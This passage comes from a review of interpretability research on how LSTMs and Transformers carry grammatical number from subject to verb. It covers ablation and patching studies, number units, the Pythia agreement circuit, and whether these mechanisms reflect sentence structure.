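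Limited memory could plausibly explain the LSTM's errors too, because its number-carrying units were already in use when the second subject appeared. It explains Transformers' errors less well. When GPT-2 predicts "holds", it still has separate vectors for "keys", "man" and "cabinets", so it probably has more trouble selecting the right noun than retaining it.

Results from Amouyal and colleagues fit this view. With little reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 93.7% on structures that mainly strain memory or involve several negations, but only 46.8% on garden-path sentences, which require readers to abandon their first interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, the man did not necessarily hunt the deer. They propose that the models' larger working memory helps with nesting but not with discarding a mistaken interpretation, though they did not test this directly.

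Transformers may also make attraction errors because people make them in the text used for training. Models from the same family share training data and behave more alike than models from different families. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that human errors in the training data could explain this, but they did not examine the data.

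## How do the networks carry number from subject to verb?

LSTMs and Transformers both carry the subject's number to the verb through a few components that researchers can locate and manipulate. In one LSTM, two of the 1,300 units carry most of this information when other nouns come between the subject and the verb. In a Transformer with a billion parameters, 18 neurons and one attention head account for about 80% of the effect. Researchers understand much less about how either network determines which noun is the subject.

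A network that chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because of the word "keys" has to do three things:

1. Register that "keys" is plural.
2. Carry that information to the point where it predicts the verb.
3. Make "are" more probable than "is".

An LSTM can keep the number of "keys" in its state while it reads "to the cabinet". A Transformer predicts the verb from its vector at "cabinet", so the number of "keys" has to move to that position. Only attention can move it, because the rest of each layer is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The feed-forward network's units are the "neurons" in most of the studies below.

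### Ablation and patching

Classifiers cannot show whether a network uses the information in its state, so researchers also intervene on the state, mainly by ablation and patching.

Ablation removes a component's effect by replacing its activation (output value) with zero or with its average over many sentences. If the network then makes more agreement errors, it was relying on that component.

Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another sentence. A researcher might run the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and save one component's activation, then run it on "The key to the cabinet" with the saved activation in place of the original. Nothing else is altered, so if "are" becomes more probable, that component must carry information about number.

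The components that researchers identify can depend on which pair of sentences they choose. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different contrasts for the same task can lead to different sets of components, and that a set found with one template does not always generalise to paraphrases.

### Changing an LSTM's state at the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained classifiers to recover the verb's number from the state of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM at each word. A classifier that used the second layer's memory was 91% accurate on average when the LSTM went on to choose the right verb, but only 65% accurate when it chose the wrong one. For the wrong choices, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor, so some errors seemed to begin with a poor record of the subject's number.

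The researchers therefore adjusted the LSTM's state slightly just after the subject, in the direction that moved the classifiers' predictions towards the correct answer. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original English sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce sentences.

The first of these gains is only 3 of the 41 original sentences. The second is better evidence, at 18 of 369 nonce sentences. The adjustment required knowing the correct answer, so it is not a practical way to improve an LSTM. But it shows that the state at the subject influences the choice of a verb at least four words later.

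### Two units that store number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for individual units that carry number. They set each of the 1,300 units in the same LSTM to zero, one at a time, and tested the network on template sentences. Two units stood out because removing one lowered accuracy only for singular subjects, and removing the other lowered it only for plural subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10%.

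| Example | Intact LSTM | Without singular unit | Without plural unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| Wikipedia sentences (2016 test) | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

The gates explain how such a unit can retain the subject's number. An LSTM unit updates its memory c at word t by

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ,

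where c̃ₜ is the new information, and i and f are the input and forget gates, as in the mLSTM. In "The boy near the cars", the singular unit should clear its memory and open its input gate at "boy". If f is then close to 1 and i close to 0 until the verb, the equation reduces to cₜ ≈ cₜ₋₁, and "cars" leaves the memory unchanged. The measured gates of both units behaved roughly this way. The units' output connections also separated singular from plural verbs, as the last of the three jobs requires.

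Removing either unit did little harm when the subject was next to its verb, because other units also carried number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these other units, which held the number of the most recent noun. After "The boy near the cars", they indicated plural. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences.

Attraction errors may occur when the short-range units outweigh the two long-range units. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb. Giulianelli and colleagues found that information about the subject was already poor at the subject itself, which seems to conflict with this observation. Both may be right, because their classifiers used the whole state, and the two long-range units are a small part of it. Neither group tested this explanation.

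### What controls the gates?

The two number units work only if their gates open at the subject and stay closed at other nouns. To find units that could control this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict, from the LSTM's state, how many phrases were still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", six phrases are open at "teachers" and two at "are". The regression model explained 85% of the variation in this number on new sentences. When they removed all the units that the regression model relied on most at once, the LSTM became less accurate at agreement across an intervening noun.

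The activity of one of these units, unit 1150, rose between the subject and its verb and dropped immediately afterwards. It stayed high even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. The unit also had unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units. When active, it pushed their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which lets them keep the subject's number.

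This is good evidence that the LSTM uses some information about structure, because a unit that switched off at the first verb would fail after a relative clause. The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units. Only the number units, when removed alone, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance in the hard cases. The LSTM has only one pair of these units, so its failures on long nested clauses are unsurprising.

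### Neurons in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied patching to five sizes of GPT-2 and two other Transformers. For each sentence beginning, they calculated the ratio

y = P(wrong verb form) / P(right verb form),

then changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, and calculated the ratio again for the same two verb forms. The total effect is the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1. To measure the effect of one neuron, they left the sentence alone and gave only that neuron the value it would have had after the change.

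Suppose "are" is 1/30 as probable as "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and 20 times as probable after "The keys to the cabinet". The total effect is 20 ÷ (1/30) − 1 = 599. If patching one neuron raises the first ratio from 1/30 to 1/25, that neuron's effect is (1/25) ÷ (1/30) − 1 = 0.2.

When the subject was next to the verb, the effects of the most important neurons grew steadily towards the top layers. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two mechanisms, one for adjacent subjects and one for separated ones, much like the short-range and long-range units of the LSTM. One likely reason for the difference is that a Transformer predicts an adjacent verb from the subject's own position, so it doesn't have to move number information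 from another position.

XLNet, a Transformer trained to predict words in many different orders, had the same pattern of effects in all sentences, so the Transformer architecture does not always produce the second mechanism. The effects were tiny in GPT-2 with random weights, so training had produced nearly all of the effects seen in the trained model.

GPT-2 also used more of the same neurons for grammatically similar constructions. But Finlayson and colleagues could not identify attention heads that carried number. When they patched the heads one at a time, the effects were inconsistent across constructions and mostly cancelled out.

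### One circuit through training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, gives a much more complete account for Pythia, a family of left-to-right Transformers with copies saved throughout training. The researchers examined one model with 1 billion parameters and ten with 410 million, each of the ten trained with a different random seed. They looked for the circuit, the set of components that together handle agreement, using sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors".

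They measured agreement by the gap

G = average of ln[P(right verb form) / P(wrong verb form)].

For the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model, G was 3.48, so the correct verb form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Two measures describe how much of this gap depends on a given set of components.

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the components are ablated to their average values:

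necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G.

Sufficiency is how far patching moves the model towards the answer for the partner sentence, in which the subject has the other number:

sufficiency = (G − G after patching) / (G − G for the partner sentence).

All the gaps in this formula compare the same two verb forms, so the gap for the partner sentence is negative. A sufficiency of 100% means that patching the components has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

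The models learned agreement early. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version. At step 512 of 143,000, every model preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, so all scored below 2%. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 99.0% and the smaller models had a median score of 96.9%. The final scores were slightly lower, at 94.8% and 91.7%.

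The circuit kept changing after that. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the table gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on both measures. It also gives the scores of two attention heads, one in layer 15 (the last layer) and one in layer 13. Each score is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Head in layer 15 | Head in layer 13 |
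|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The smaller models developed similarly during training. In the eight whose training ran smoothly, the number of neurons was between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 and between 6 and 58 at the end. The most important head changed in six of the ten models.

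In one of the other two, training became unstable for a while. Its agreement accuracy did not fall, but none of the 12 neurons that had been enough at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. A model's score can therefore stay steady while the way it produces that score changes completely, and two models with the same architecture and the same score may use different components.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

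Yao and colleagues then built the smallest circuit they could for the finished 1-billion-parameter model. It has ten neurons at the subject's position, the head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. Ablating these components reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, and patching them changed it to −2.29. The partner sentence has a gap of −3.48, so

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 78%,

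sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 83%.

Keeping the same head but including every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised the figures by only 5 points.

Each part of the circuit does one of the three jobs:

- The ten neurons at the subject are strongly active for plural nouns and nearly inactive for singular nouns and for words that are not nouns. The circuit thus seems to treat singular as the default.
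- The head copies the number to the position of the prediction. Its output consists of 256 values, but the researchers found a single direction in them that accounts for essentially all of its effect on agreement.
- Of the last eight neurons, three favour the right verb form. The other five oppose it, and ablating all five widens the gap by about 25%. It is not clear why the model has them.

The circuit also worked on sentences that the researchers had not used to find it. Its necessity was 76% and its sufficiency 80% across object relative clauses. On 80 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%. New nouns and verbs made little difference. But when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. The last eight neurons may be specialised for predictions made directly after a noun.

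A second head also carries some of the number signal. Yao and colleagues left out the lowest layer's feed-forward network, where the model may first register number, because ablating it disrupted the model's predictions too much for a useful test. They also chose some of the neurons by hand, so a smaller or better circuit may exist.

By the end of training, the head in layer 13 took about half as much number information from the preposition as from the subject. A preposition has no number of its own, so an earlier layer must have copied the number there. The same kind of copying may have distorted Tran and colleagues' attention analysis.

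### Do constructions and languages share components?

If a model has a general mechanism for agreement, it should use some of the same components for "the keys are" and "those keys". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested this in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025). For each of the 67 BLiMP tests, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Two random selections of that size would share about 1% of their units.

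Tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40% of their units with one another on average. The three kinds of agreement in BLiMP (between subject and verb, determiner and noun, and pronoun and antecedent) shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other constructions. Ablating the units selected for a test lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

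The evidence for a mechanism specific to agreement is weaker than these figures suggest. The agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that responded when the researchers replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one, making the sentence odd but not ungrammatical. The researchers ablated the units for each test but did not check whether the shared units caused the loss of accuracy. They describe their analyses as mainly correlational.

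Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, raised a similar objection and used patching instead, though not on agreement. They found that the same few attention heads mattered in questions, relative clauses and other constructions where a word such as "who" stands for a noun phrase missing later in the sentence. They found no such common mechanism for words such as "any", which need a negative or similar context. Sharing therefore has to be tested for each rule, because it is not a general property of how Transformers handle grammar.

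In one multilingual model, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that languages with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. The overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for Tamil and Breton.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, used patching to compare attention heads across 29 languages and five families of models. Within each model, the important heads were more similar between two languages that mark person or number on the verb than between one that does and one that does not. English resembled the languages that mark the verb more closely in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending ("she speaks"), than elsewhere. The similarity between languages thus seems to depend on whether the verb has to change its form.

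However, their prompts were conjugation exercises, in which the model received an infinitive and a pronoun and had to supply the verb form. The pronoun came directly before the verb, and no other noun could be mistaken for the subject. The results therefore concern how models carry person and number, not how they find the subject of a sentence.

### Is a number channel a representation of hierarchy?

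A network that simply made the verb agree with the first noun would also have to register a number, carry it to the verb and favour the matching form. Patching could reveal a small, reliable circuit in such a network too. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject, so comparing them can show what carries that number, but not why the network used "keys" rather than "cabinet".

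The Pythia results are evidence against the simplest rules, such as agreeing with the first noun. The circuit still had a sufficiency of 85% in sentences like "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where the subject is not the first noun. A rule of agreeing with the noun that has no preposition before its article would handle that sentence, but it fails on sentences like "The guards that the doctor liked", where the circuit also worked. Something in the model must select the subject in both types of sentence, but Yao and colleagues do not identify it. They tested their ten plural-sensitive neurons only on nouns at the start of a text, so it is unknown whether those neurons respond less to a noun inside a modifier.

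*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an agreement mechanism in models from GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It includes prompts with broken word order, such as "There key near the boxes", to check that the models use the head noun rather than its position. But "key" is still the first noun in that prompt, so the test leaves open whether the models use the head noun or just the first noun.

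*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a Transformer with two layers and one head per layer, trained on artificial sentences with up to three prepositional phrases. It chose the verb that agreed with the subject over 99% of the time, however many phrases the sentence had. Classifiers could recover hierarchical information from the network's states, but removing that information did not stop the network from choosing the right verb. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs.

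The study takes the constant accuracy as evidence against shortcuts, but a model using the first-noun rule would also have constant accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a Transformer handles sentences that require hierarchy.

A more direct test would change a network's representation of structure without changing the number of any noun. Linzen and colleagues' fragments "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy" would suit this test, since a single function word determines which noun the next verb agrees with. If patching a component from one fragment into the other made the network's verb agree with the other noun, that component would help select the subject.

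*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered BERT's information about whether a word was inside a relative clause, then measured agreement errors on verbs outside the clause. In layers 5 to 8 of 12, the change affected errors partly as predicted. Strengthening the information that the verb was outside the clause reduced errors by at most 2 percentage points, but BERT already made few errors on these sentences. Classifiers could recover the information from every layer, yet changing it had the expected effect only in the middle ones. BERT therefore seems to use some information about clause structure when it chooses a verb, though less than a classifier can find.
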